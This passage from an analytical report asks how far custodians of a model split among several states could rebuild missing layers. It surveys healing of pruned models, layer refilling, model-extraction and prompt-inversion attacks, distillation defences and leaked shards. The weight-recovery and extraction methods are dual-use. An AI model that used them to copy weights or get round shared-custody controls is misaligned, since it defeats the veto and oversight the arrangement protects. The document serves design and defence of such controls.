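The largest healing run that Shrestha and colleagues examined was another team's work on Minitron, a 4-billion-weight model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Minitron was trained further on about 94 billion tokens, with the original model as its teacher. After Shrestha and colleagues healed it some more, it still scored only 49% as high as the original on GSM8K and 34% as high on a programming test. They tested the public version, which precedes the final stages of Minitron's training. Those stages included mathematics and programming, and Minitron's developers reported better results after them.

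Minitron's healing used 94 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta reported using to train Llama 3.1. The million answers for Qwen come to at most 8 billion tokens, given the limit on their length. Retraining on less than 1% as many tokens as the original training did not restore mathematical ability in these experiments. The results are little evidence of what a coalition could recover if it were willing to train on 5% or 10% as many, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible.

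Healing also doesn't replace the layers that pruning removed. It trains the remaining layers to compensate for them, but some of the lost ability may depend on the original depth. A coalition of custodians has no reason to keep its model small and would put new layers in the gap, so in the long run it will probably recover more of the lost ability than healing a pruned model would.

### Which abilities return first

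In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tracked six abilities in four small models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Mathematics and function calling (writing a correctly formed request to another program) collapsed in every model. The researchers then trained the models further on either 1 million or 4.48 million tokens to restore lost abilities. The figures are percentages of the intact model's score.

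| Model and layers removed | Ability | After pruning | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2 of 16 | Function calling | 0 | 88 | 90 |
| | Mathematics | 7 | 38 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of 28 | Function calling | 0 | 54 | 62 |
| | Mathematics | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 4 of 24 | Function calling | 5 | 93 | 77 |
| | Mathematics | 6 | 15 | 34 |
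| OLMo-2-1B, 2 of 16 | Function calling | 4 | 97 | 98 |
| | Mathematics | 2 | 21 | 37 |

How far an ability fell immediately after pruning did not predict how quickly it would recover. Function calling fell as far as mathematics but recovered most of the loss in three of the four models. Function calling depends heavily on format, which a model can relearn from a modest number of examples, whereas calculation seems to need something that short training doesn't rebuild. These results somewhat overstate how well healing works, because the training data closely matched the tests and the intact models had written its answers.

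Short trials can misjudge how well a shard is protected. Dhoka and colleagues ran healing trials of up to 300,000 tokens per ability and extrapolated from the results. For Qwen and SmolLM2, the fitted curves levelled off at 10% and 4% of the original mathematics score, but longer runs reached 29% and 34%. For Llama, the forecast was too high. It predicted full recovery at 4.48 million tokens, but actual recovery was 58%. A short trial can't distinguish an ability that returns slowly from one that has stopped returning, so an assessor who relied on one could easily conclude that a shard was irreplaceable when replacing it would only take longer training.

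Pruning also weakened the effects of the models' safety training. The intact models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests, while the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. How far healing restored these rates depended on whether its training data included refusals. A coalition that rebuilt a model without accounting for this might end up with one that is less capable and refuses fewer unsafe requests than the model the custodians agreed to run.

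### Removing a slice of every layer

Expert pruning resembles a split by expert, much as layer pruning resembles a split by layer. It shrinks a mixture-of-experts model by deleting some of the experts in each layer. If five custodians each hold a fifth of the experts in every layer, four of them together have 80% of each layer's experts and can restrict the router to those.

Some layers tolerate losing most of the experts picked for each token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested OLMoE, a small open model whose router picks eight experts per token. Removing seven of the eight at any one of the early or middle layers tested raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. The last layer was much more sensitive. Removing two experts there raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. But these tests changed one layer at a time, whereas a custodian who refuses takes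 experts out of every layer, and the errors would add up.

Studies that prune experts throughout a model find that the results depend on which experts they remove. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, kept the set of experts that could best reproduce each layer's original output, then slightly adjusted those experts' weights. On mathematics and programming, this beat the best earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points on the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 and up to 16 on Mixtral, with the clearest gains when they removed many experts. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, explain that the choice is difficult because experts work in combination, so the value of one depends on which others remain. Their method accounts for this,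 and it also had its largest advantage at high removal rates and on long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

A coalition can use only the experts that the treaty assigned to its members. Because results can differ by 15 points even between competing methods of choosing experts, a coalition's arbitrary set would probably do worse than the published results for the same number of experts. The loss may still be modest with only a fifth of the experts missing, because choice matters most when few remain. A coalition of two, with 60% missing, would lose much more. The split's designers could use the same pruning methods in reverse, spreading experts that depend on one another across custodians so that no four shards work well without the fifth, but none of these studies tested this.

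A split by expert could also withhold a particular subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes training that moves hazardous knowledge into added experts, which the developer can then remove. In a Qwen3.5 model, removing them cut the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above guessing, while the score on general knowledge fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. A treaty could give one custodian these experts, and thus a veto over a sensitive field, while the others kept the model for ordinary uses. However, the test measured only what the model lost on removal, and a coalition with suitable texts could try to teach it the subject again.

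There is less evidence about ordinary cross-layer splits, in which each custodian has a slice of the weights inside every block. The closest study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), removed individual neurons, the small computing units within an expert. Qwen3 kept about 93% of its average performance after losing the least important 25% of these neurons, but its programming and mathematics scores fell almost to zero when the 25% were chosen at random. After losing 50%, it kept at most 61% of its average performance, even when the neurons were carefully selected.

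Removing an even slice of every layer would probably be closer to the random removal than to the careful one. This counts against what Martic and colleagues expected, that a missing slice would be easy to replace, at least for a model trained without dropout. But it concerns only the immediate damage. A model that scores zero after losing a quarter of its neurons might relearn quickly, since every layer still has three quarters of its weights and new ones could train alongside them. There is no measurement of this to rely on, so an assessor should treat how much training it takes to complete a cross-layer split as unknown.

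### Refilling a lost block during training

Pruning studies leave the gap empty. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, filled it, though for a different purpose. They wanted to train models on cheap rented computers that can drop out at any time, taking a block of consecutive layers with them. The usual protection is to save regular copies of the whole model. Their method, CheckFree, keeps no copies and rebuilds the lost block i from the blocks on either side:

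Wᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁) / (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁)

W stands for a block's weights, and ω is the squared size of its latest training correction, so the neighbour that is still learning faster counts for more in the average. The new block then trains with the rest, at a learning rate 10% above normal. On a 500-million-weight model, averaging the two neighbours worked best, followed by copying one neighbour, and starting the lost block from random numbers worked worst.

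The largest model had 1.5 billion weights and 24 layers in six blocks. Each failure removed one block of four layers, or 17% of the total, which is close to one custodian's share in a five-way split. The researchers simulated a 16% chance of failure per hour. After 30,000 training steps, the models that had repeatedly lost layers were only slightly worse than one that had lost none. Perplexity on web text was 16.07 without failures, 17.59 with CheckFree and 17.07 with an extended version called CheckFree+. The corresponding loss values were 2.78, 2.87 and 2.84.

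The paper doesn't report how long the model took to recover from each failure, but its figures for the 500-million-weight model allow a rough estimate. Dividing total training time by time per step gives 10,000 steps to reach the target loss without failures and 14,500 with CheckFree at a 5% hourly failure rate. The run with failures lasted 368 hours, so it would have had about 18 failures if the rate covers the whole model, or about 74 if it applies separately to each of four middle blocks. Each refill therefore added about 60 to 250 steps on average, or 0.6% to 2.5% of a run without failures.

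If this estimate is right, replacing a middle block during training sets the model back very little. But the estimate is an average over a period that includes the early steps, when a block has learned little and the blocks around it are still changing quickly and can adapt to its replacement.

The paper also gives a recovery time of around 30 seconds, which covers getting the lost stage running again on a new machine but not the time the model needs to regain its performance.

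Averaging may not suit a finished model. When Garcia merged two neighbouring layers of the trained GPT-2 Medium into one average layer, perplexity rose by 677%, whereas deleting a layer raised it by about 5%. Two trained layers can have similar effects while using their weights quite differently, so their average reproduces neither layer's effect. Garcia did not train the model after the merge, and training might change the result. A coalition could also avoid averaging by starting with new layers that add nothing to the running sum. The model would then initially behave exactly as if the missing layers had been deleted, but the new layers could learn.

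Blagoev and colleagues found the first and last blocks harder to replace. Each has only one neighbour and a specialised function, so replacing it with a copy of that neighbour caused a large drop in performance. CheckFree+ prepares for such a loss by swapping the order of the first two blocks, and of the last two, for half of the training data, so that each neighbour learns the end block's function. It also gives the neighbours copies of the table that turns tokens into numbers and of the weights that score possible next tokens. This preparation slows training slightly even when nothing fails.

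Neither version can rebuild two adjacent blocks lost together, because each missing block then lacks a surviving neighbour on one side. In a five-way split, the method would fail if custodians B and C both refused, but not if B and D did. The coalition could still try other ways of training a replacement.

A project that trains its model across several countries would have good reason to use something like CheckFree+, since sites will sometimes fail. But training a block's neighbours to stand in for it weakens the veto of the custodian who will hold it. Full resilience to accidental failure also brings some resilience to deliberate withdrawal, so the project's members should decide before training starts whether they would rather have that resilience or a stronger veto.

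### From a pruner's position to a coalition's

A pruner starts with the whole model, chooses what to remove, and can consult the original at any time during the repair. A coalition has none of these advantages, except for whatever its members saved when they ran the model together.

In an experiment by Shrestha and colleagues, a Llama-3.1-8B missing a quarter of its layers recovered more of its score on the writing tests when it trained on the intact model's answers. It recovered 32% after training on a public set of prompts with other authors' answers, and 63% after training on the intact model's own answers to the same prompts. In a similar comparison with a different set of prompts, about half of the benefit of using the intact model's answers came from summarising, where the model had almost stopped producing usable summaries. The rest came mostly from programming and mathematics, with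 mathematics rising from 32% to 72%.

So a coalition without such answers could be in a much weaker position than the healing studies suggest. It could instead use answers from another strong model, or problems with checkable solutions, which need no teacher. Shrestha and colleagues tried the second option as a further stage of healing, rewarding two models for correct answers to mathematics problems. Mistral rose from 40% to 61% of its original mathematics score, and Qwen from 33% to 42%, although Mistral's gain disappeared when training went on too long.

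Records of the activations on both sides of the gap would be worth even more, at least at first. Yun and colleagues replaced a whole run of missing layers with one matrix M, chosen to predict the missing correction from the sum that reaches the gap:

M = argmin ‖X_pre M − Δ‖²

Fitting the matrix is ordinary linear regression, which a computer solves directly without training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has about 17 million numbers and replaces seven layers that have about 1.5 billion. The researchers measured accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 36%.

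| Layers missing from Llama-3.1-8B | Gap left empty | Gap filled with the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% (intact) | |
| 7 of 32 | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| 11 of 32 | 44.7% | 53.9% |

With seven of its 32 layers missing, slightly more than a fifth, the model did little better than guessing. Filling the gap with a fitted matrix took almost no computation and restored the model to about three quarters of the intact model's margin over guessing. Like all multiple-choice results, this one probably overstates how well the model would do at mathematics and programming. Only a coalition that includes the custodians on both sides of the gap, and has their records, has the data to fit the matrix.

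Other differences favour the coalition. Most healing studies aim to repair a model with only one or a few processors, while a state can afford a large training run. It may also have the original training data. It can fill the gap with new layers and train every weight it holds, whereas most of these studies trained small added matrices. Even the studies with disappointing recovery are therefore a poor basis for a lower limit on a coalition's costs.

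If four custodians combine their layers without the fifth, the evidence suggests they could recover a usable but impaired model with very little training. It would answer factual questions and handle familiar formats fairly well, but make many more mistakes in calculation and code. Whether that is enough depends on what the coalition wants the model for. An intact 7-billion-weight model solves most of the school math problems in GSM8K, so a healed model that fails a third of them would be useless for advanced research, the main reason several states might build a joint model.

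How much training would restore that level of ability is still unknown. To match a coalition's situation, an experiment would remove a fixed block of consecutive layers, a fifth of the total, from a large open model and insert new ones. It would then train the model on ordinary text for 1%, 5% and 10% of the original training budget, and test it on mathematics, programming and long tasks at each stage. It would also repeat this with the block at each position in the network, because the custodian of the first layers may have a much stronger veto than the custodian of the middle ones.

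## What running the model together reveals about the missing layers

Each time the custodians answer a query together, they produce records that could help some of them run the model without the others. To take part, C must send D the output of layers 41–60 in a form that D can read and keep. How useful these records are to a coalition depends on which boundary they come from and how many the coalition has.

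### Who sees what

A coalition's access to the missing block can stand at four levels:

- no queries: it has its own layers and ordinary training text
- answers only: it also has prompts and the whole model's replies to them
- activations on one side: it also knows what went into the missing block or what came out
- activations on both sides: it has matching inputs and outputs for the missing block

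Most research on copying models concerns outsiders who see only the model's replies. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who sends prompts, collects replies up to some query budget and trains a copy on them. By contrast, a custodian starts with a fifth of the weights and sits at one or two of the boundaries between its own layers and those of other custodians.

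| Who refuses | What enters the missing block | What leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The text, known to whoever wrote the query | Activations, seen by B |
| B | Activations from A | Activations, seen by C |
| C | Activations from B | Activations, seen by D |
| D | Activations from C | Activations, seen by E |
| E | Activations from D | The chosen token, seen by A and the user |

Records of the missing block's outputs are much more useful to a coalition than records of its inputs. Suppose C refuses and the other four still have the text of past queries. A and B can run that text through layers 1–40 again to recompute the inputs to C's block, but nobody can recompute its outputs without C's layers. If D recorded those outputs when they arrived, the coalition has both the inputs and the outputs, even if B logged nothing. Each custodian's veto therefore depends on what the next custodian in the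 chain has kept.

A custodian acting alone has more layers to replace but may still have good records. When E submits its own query, it knows the text and sees the activations that arrive from D, so it has the input and output of the 80 layers it is missing. A knows the text and the answer but nothing about what happens between layer 20 and the final token. C has the input and output of layers 1–40 for its own queries. For layers 61–100, it has the activations it sent to D and the answer that came back. A and E together have the input and output of the 60 layers between them.

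The custodians in the middle may also learn more about the text than the rules intend. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) studies how a participant could recover the prompt in almost the same arrangement, with layers divided evenly among participants who exchange activations. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, reconstructed inputs accurately by searching for text whose activations match the observed ones. Adding random noise to the activations or deleting some of them didn't prevent this. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) extends the concern to the answers, since each new token goes back through the chain. Matching presumably requires a working copy of the earlier layers or a close approximation, so B couldn't easily do it without A's shard. But a custodian with such a copy could check what a query is about even if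 A doesn't disclose it.

### What answers give away

An answer token is one choice out of perhaps 60,000, so it carries at most 16 bits of information. The activations for one token at one boundary take up 160,000 bits in the imaginary model. Much of that is probably redundant, but a coalition that sees only answers still learns far less from each query than one that sees activations.

The intact model's answers are still useful for repairing a damaged one. In pruning experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, training a damaged model on the intact model's own replies roughly doubled how much of its performance on writing tests it recovered. This kind of imitation is all a coalition needs. It differs from recovering the actual weights, and *From Models to Services* (2026) treats the two as separate lines of research. Exact recovery has progressed much less, and Zhao and colleagues call complete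 recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

In the best-known case of exact recovery, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final projection layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the public interface for less than $20. This layer turns the model's last list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries. With enough scores, an outsider can work out the length of the list, which is the model's width, and then the layer itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its inputs. The researchers also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 and estimated that recovering the layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

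The method relied on interfaces that let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see some of the resulting probabilities. Having both features made it about ten times cheaper than having only one. After the researchers warned OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper suggests defences such as refusing queries that use both features, limiting the number of such queries and adding noise to the scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes noise that depends on a secret function of the model's internal state, so someone who repeated a query would presumably get the same noise and couldn't average it away.

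For a layer split, the result matters mainly to E. In a model with a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 60,000, the projection layer has 600 million weights, about 0.5% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it, because those are not linear. E can make recovering even the projection layer much harder by releasing only the chosen token, without any probabilities.

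Developers have also tried to alter a model's answers so that copies trained on them turn out worse. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that whether one such defence counts as effective depends on how many queries the attacker is assumed to make, what other data they have and how they use the interface. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a realistic attacker would go on to train the copy by rewarding good results, which makes a poor first copy much less of an obstacle. A state with a large computing budget could do this extra training.

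### Hiding the first layers or the last

A coalition of custodians has the model's answers and most of its weights. The closest experiment to this situation with language models is in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024). Huang, Li and colleagues wanted customers to be able to run a model on their own machines but not steal it, so they hid a few layers in protected hardware and left the rest exposed. They call their method for choosing the hidden layers SOLID.

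They tested five open models: Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). The simulated attacker knew the architecture and the exposed weights, put random numbers in place of the hidden ones, and trained the result on the complete model's answers. The researchers then calculated a distillation ratio,

R = average score of the copy / average score of the original,

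and averaged it over sixteen standard tests. A ratio of 100% means that the copy did as well as the original. The lowest realistic value is about 22%, not zero, because a copy that only guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right.

The clearest comparison hides two of the 80 layers in Llama2-70B, either at the start or at the end:

| Hidden layers | Factual questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Distillation ratio |
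|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 63.1% | 53.2% | 100% |
| Last two | 63.6% | 27.8% | 75% |
| First two | 23.2% | 0.0% | 22% |
| All 80 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 23% |

With the last two layers missing, the attacker recovered a model that answered factual questions as well as the original but solved only about half as many mathematics problems. The 78 exposed layers did not help the attacker when the first two were missing instead.

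The pattern held across all four models in the main results table. The ratio was 74–89% when only the last layer was hidden, 22–25% when SOLID hid the first one or two layers, and 22–26% when the entire model was hidden. (The paper's text gives the share of Llama2-70B that SOLID hid as 1.25%, but that figure belongs to the last-layer scheme. SOLID hid two of 80 layers, or 2.5%, which matches the table.) More queries did not close the gap. When the researchers increased the number of examples for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000, the ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden.

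The researchers also varied which layers they hid, hiding one at a time in the 7-billion-weight models and two at a time in Phi-2. All of these models have 32 layers. The ratios from this experiment are based on average scores, so they differ slightly from the ones above.

| Hidden layer (counting from 0) | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 (this layer and the next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 26% | 29% |
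| 16 | 37% | 29% | 73% |
| 20 | 51% | 30% | 71% |
| 24 | 69% | 42% | 77% |
| 28 | 80% | 49% | 86% |
| 30 | 86% | 64% | 88% |
| All | 31% | 26% | 26% |

Huang and colleagues use "transition layer" for the point where protection starts to fall. They place it at about layer 14 in Llama2-7B and layer 24 in Mistral-7B, two models of the same size and depth. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only the first two layers gave strong protection. In OPT-350M, a small older model, hiding layers in the middle worked best. In a large model, the first layers are a good guess for the best ones to hide, but an assessor would have to measure how far the protection extends.

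The average ratio also doesn't show that some abilities came back much better than others. With layer 24 of Llama2-7B hidden, the copy scored 49.7% on MMLU, above the original's 45.8%, but only 0.8% on GSM8K, where the original scored 20.2%. Half of the attacker's basic query set came from MMLU's own training questions, which probably explains the copy's higher MMLU score. A coalition that wants a model for mathematics would find many of the later layers harder to replace than it would expect from the ratios.

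### How much work the attacker did

The failed copies had very little training. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 51,000 examples contain at most 26 million tokens and 500,000 contain at most 256 million. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so even the largest query set is at most about 0.013% of that, although the attacker went through it several times. The learning rate was also low for a layer that starts as random numbers. Meta used the same rate to fine-tune finished models, and it is about a fifteenth of the rate Meta used to train the 7-billion-weight version from scratch.

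This changes how to interpret the finding that hiding two layers is as secure as hiding all 80. Nobody could train a whole 70-billion-weight model from scratch on so little data, so the copy of the fully hidden model was bound to fail. The copy missing two layers also failed with this much training, but the experiment can't show that both would still fail with a hundred or a thousand times as much. They seem very unlikely to need equal amounts of training. The tests are also insensitive to improvement in weak copies, which can get much better at predicting text before they solve their first mathematics problem. Measuring the copies' loss would have been more informative.

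SOLID's method for choosing layers assumes that the attacker trains on a small dataset, which would hardly move the weights of a large network. It replaces candidate layers with random numbers and measures the loss before any retraining. For Llama2-7B, this initial loss predicted the final ratio with a correlation of −0.98. An assessor could use it as a fast first test of which shards resist a quick attack. But a state that retrains the model on hundreds of billions of tokens will move the weights a long way, so the initial loss may predict little in that case.

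### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support their preference for early layers with a theorem about an infinitely deep transformer with one hidden layer. Suppose an attacker replaces that layer with an imperfect copy whose weights have some randomness. According to the theorem, if the hidden layer comes before a certain critical depth, the copy's output almost certainly collapses, so that the lists for all tokens become the same up to scale and the model can't distinguish them. If the hidden layer comes after that depth, at least some models avoid the collapse on some inputs, whatever weights the attacker chooses.

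The model in the theorem has only attention, which mixes information between tokens. It leaves out the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds about two thirds of the weights in a standard layer. With attention alone, every layer moves the tokens closer to a common average, and an infinite number of layers blends them completely. But this also happens in the intact model. According to the proof's lemmas, the part the tokens share doubles at each layer, while the differences between them grow by a smaller factor. The shared part therefore dominates eventually, unless it starts at exactly zero. So for ordinary inputs, the collapse doesn't distinguish a failed copy from the original model.

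Another gap in the proof is that it treats the eigenvectors of the attention matrix (the directions that the matrix only stretches) as perpendicular to one another. That is true of symmetric matrices, but attention matrices are generally not symmetric.

It is still plausible that an error made early passes through more layers that can amplify it. Treaty designers can't use the theorem to locate the transition in a real network, and the measured positions vary too much for them to rely on a general rule.

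### When a public model can fill the gap

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, an earlier study of image classifiers, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about partial hiding. They examined models partly shielded in secure enclaves, hardware that runs code and holds data without letting the machine's owner read either. Enclaves can make a model up to 50 times slower, so several designs protect only the part that seems most sensitive.

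The researchers tested five such designs on three kinds of network and four sets of images. Their attacker took a public model with the same architecture, copied in the exposed weights, and trained the result on labels it got by querying the protected model, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training images. A second attacker had the public model and the labels but none of the exposed weights. The table gives the average accuracy of each copy as a multiple of the second attacker's.

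| Hidden part | Relative accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 |
| First four layers | 4.03 |
| Last layer | 3.92 |
| Largest 1% of the weights | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of the layers | 3.76 |
| Everything | 1.00 |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 3.76 to 3.92, against 4.24 with everything exposed. That range excludes the design that hides the first four layers and one that also disguises the exposed weights, which did no better than hiding nothing. In one typical case, a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into ten categories, the copy made from answers alone was right 20% of the time. Using the exposed weights raised this to 88% when the last layer was hidden and 94% when the first four were. To limit the attacker to what answers alone allow, the designers would have had to hide an average of 82% to 95% of the computation, depending on which part they hid first.

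Huang and colleagues needed to hide only 2.5% of Llama2-70B to get a similar result. The difference is most likely because Huang's attacker started with random numbers in place of the missing layers, whereas Zhang's started with layers from a public model. The protected classifiers had begun as public models, so the public layers were already close to the hidden ones.

This would also explain why hiding early layers worked less well than hiding the last one. The early layers of an image classifier detect edges and textures that are useful for almost any picture, so a public model's early layers make good substitutes. The last layer depends on the categories the classifier sorts images into. Layers from language models trained separately from random starting points wouldn't fit together so easily, because each model develops its own internal representations.

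For a joint project, the model's starting point may therefore matter more than where the shard sits in the network. If the members start from an open model and train it further, every custodian can fill a gap with the open model's layers and is in the same position as Zhang's attacker. This may remove most of the members' vetoes. If they train from random numbers and no member keeps an earlier version, a coalition is closer to the position of Huang's attacker.

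### Matching inputs and outputs

Activations from both sides of the gap make the missing block easier to replace, because the coalition can train a substitute directly on the outputs the block should produce. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) criticises partial enclave designs for this reason. When an enclave returns its results to the exposed part of the model, an observer can record the enclave's inputs and outputs and use them to train substitute layers.

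Research on model compression shows that this can take little data. *TOAST* (2024) replaced single blocks of image transformers with linear maps fitted on 500 samples. The same blocks were easy or hard to replace across datasets, and larger models tolerated skipped blocks better at nearly every position. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces a run of language-model layers with one linear map, fitted using only the activations before and after the run. Yun and colleagues used a similar method to restore most of what Llama-3.1-8B lost when seven of its layers were removed.

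How well a linear map can replace a block depends on the block's position. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) measured R², the share of the variation in a block's output that the map reproduces. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.17 for the first block, 0.58 for block 15 and 0.93 for the last. Replacing the last block, which has 218 million weights, with a map that has 6.3 million raised perplexity by only 1.7. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, because each map's errors disturbed the input to the next. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, R² was about 0.95 at every position, so the first block isn't hard to approximate in all transformers.

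Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both the inputs and outputs of the missing layers. An attacker who can see the first layers' output has both, because the input to those layers is just the text. The attacker trained new layers with 30 passes over 51,000 examples, but got a ratio of only 22% for Llama2-70B and 22–25% for the four smaller models. This is surprising, since one or two layers with known inputs and outputs ought to be far easier to learn than a whole model.

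Part of the answer may be that early layers do something a linear fit can't capture, as the low R² of Mistral's first block suggests. The small amount of data and the training method may also contribute. But a low R² rules out only a linear substitute, whereas a coalition would use real transformer layers and could afterwards train the whole model together to correct the remaining errors. No published experiment seems to have trained a block of 20 layers this way on a large set of recorded pairs, so the results so far don't show how much a coalition would save.

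Joint use would soon produce more data than any of these studies had. At 1,500 tokens a query, about 170,000 queries would match the largest set that Huang and colleagues used, and a project answering 10,000 queries a day would reach that total in 17 days. The activations from those queries at one boundary would take up about 5 terabytes.

Joint training reveals even more. If the custodians trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the last 1% of the run would send activations for 150 billion tokens across each boundary, almost 600 times as many as in that largest set. A custodian could store these activations in about 3 petabytes. The layers would still be changing a little, so the records wouldn't match the finished model perfectly, but they would be a very good starting point for recovering the missing layers.

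### The strongest place in the chain

A probably has the strongest position, unless a public model or earlier version can supply its layers. The early layers were the hardest to replace in the large models that Huang and colleagues tested, and the hardest to imitate with a linear map in Mistral. Blagoev and colleagues also had trouble rebuilding lost blocks at the ends of a network. A is vulnerable to B, which sees everything A's layers produce. Anyone who submits queries also knows what goes into those layers.

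E reveals the least, because only a token leaves its block. This is close to what Liu and colleagues recommend for enclaves, that data should flow into the protected part and never back out to the exposed one. But the final layers are the easiest to replace from answers alone. The experiments hid only one or two final layers, whereas E would hold 20, so E's veto may be better than the results for a single last layer suggest, particularly for mathematics.

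On present evidence, C and D have the weakest positions. Their layers tend to be easier to do without, and a neighbour sees their full output. If the members want vetoes of similar strength, they might give these custodians longer runs of layers, but they would have to test how much that helps.

### Limits on queries, records and boundaries

A limit on how many queries each member may submit protects the missing layers less than it seems to, because D sees the output of C's layers for every query, whoever submitted it. Only the total number of queries limits D's records, and a total low enough to keep a coalition from collecting the data it needs would probably defeat the project's purpose, which is to use the model. Member limits do restrict how many prompts and answers each state knows, which matters more if the custodians don't share the text. In Libon and colleagues' terms, a treaty should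 state how many queries, what other data and what kind of access its vetoes are supposed to withstand.

A ban on keeping activations would protect the vetoes much better if the members obeyed it. It has to cover the custodian downstream of each block, who receives the block's outputs, since others can recompute the inputs. But each custodian runs its layers on its own machines, and the others couldn't tell if it copied a few terabytes. Enforcing the ban would require inspectors or trusted hardware at every site. The ban must also start before training does, because the records from the end of training may be the most valuable.

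Regular updates to the model wouldn't make old records worthless. A coalition can keep its old shards and the matching activations, then use them to rebuild the old version, which would lack only what the updates had added.

Adding noise to the activations at the boundaries might make records of them less useful, but strong noise would also make the joint model worse. Fan and Wang's attack still recovered text under moderate noise. That result doesn't show whether noise would hinder the training of replacement layers, but there is some reason to doubt it would, because random errors tend to average out over many examples.

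Keeping token probabilities inside E's site is the least burdensome of these measures and takes very little away from ordinary users. It prevents the known method of recovering the final layer and makes each answer less useful for training a copy. It does not protect the layers held by A, B, C or D, because the next custodian has to read each one's outputs.

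## What a leaked part of the weights is worth

A custodian can lose its veto even if nobody records any queries, because a spy or a careless engineer could give an outsider the trained weights in its shard. An imperfect copy of the whole model could also leak, for instance from the data centre where it was trained.

### A shard as a head start

A stolen layer shard can't answer queries alone, so its value to a thief is the training it saves. Let R(k) be the lowest cost of obtaining a working model for someone who already holds k of the five shards. Then R(0) is the cost of training from scratch, R(5) is zero, and the k-th shard is worth

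V(k) = R(k − 1) − R(k).

The five values always add up to R(0), so if the first few shards are worth little, the later ones must be worth a lot. The table gives three made-up examples, with R as a percentage of the cost of training from scratch:

| Shards held | Equal savings | Early shards save most | Late shards save most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 98 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 95 |
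| 3 | 40 | 12 | 85 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier experiments tried to measure R(4), the resources needed to replace one missing shard. R(4) determines how strong a lone custodian's veto is. Assessing what the first leak is worth requires R(1), for which there is much less evidence.

Trained layers already compute useful features, which reduces the training that new layers around them need. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) describes the nearest test with language models, in which small GPT-2 models started from the trained layers of larger ones. They reached the same loss as models of their own size trained from scratch in about half as many steps. One 24-layer model, started from a 48-layer model, had a loss at least about as low as the larger model's after the same number of steps. Half the layers therefore saved roughly half the work. But these models are tiny by current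 standards, and a thief with one shard of five has only a fifth of the layers.

Shards of equal size probably differ in value because of their position in the network. A's layers take ordinary text, so a thief can run them immediately and train new layers on top. C's layers take as input lists of numbers that only layers 1–40 produce. A thief who has only C's shard must train 40 new layers to produce similar lists, or train C's layers to work with different ones, which would erase some of what they learned. The first layers were also the hardest to replace in the large models that Huang and colleagues tested, so the custodian with the strongest veto may hold the shard most worth stealing.

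### Early layers recovered from image models

One experiment measured what a growing run of early layers saves. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied power analysis, which infers the numbers inside a device from its electricity use. They simulated ideal measurements of three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy |
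|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 8 | 550,000 | 84.5% |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.6% |

The simulated attack recovered working approximations of the two shallower networks, but in ResNet-18 it failed at the second-last layer. The researchers then tested how useful an incomplete recovery would be. They kept different numbers of recovered early layers, filled the remaining layers with random numbers, and trained each network on up to 50,000 labelled images until it came within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. In all three networks, keeping more recovered layers substantially reduced the number of images needed. The paper plots this reduction but doesn't state its size.

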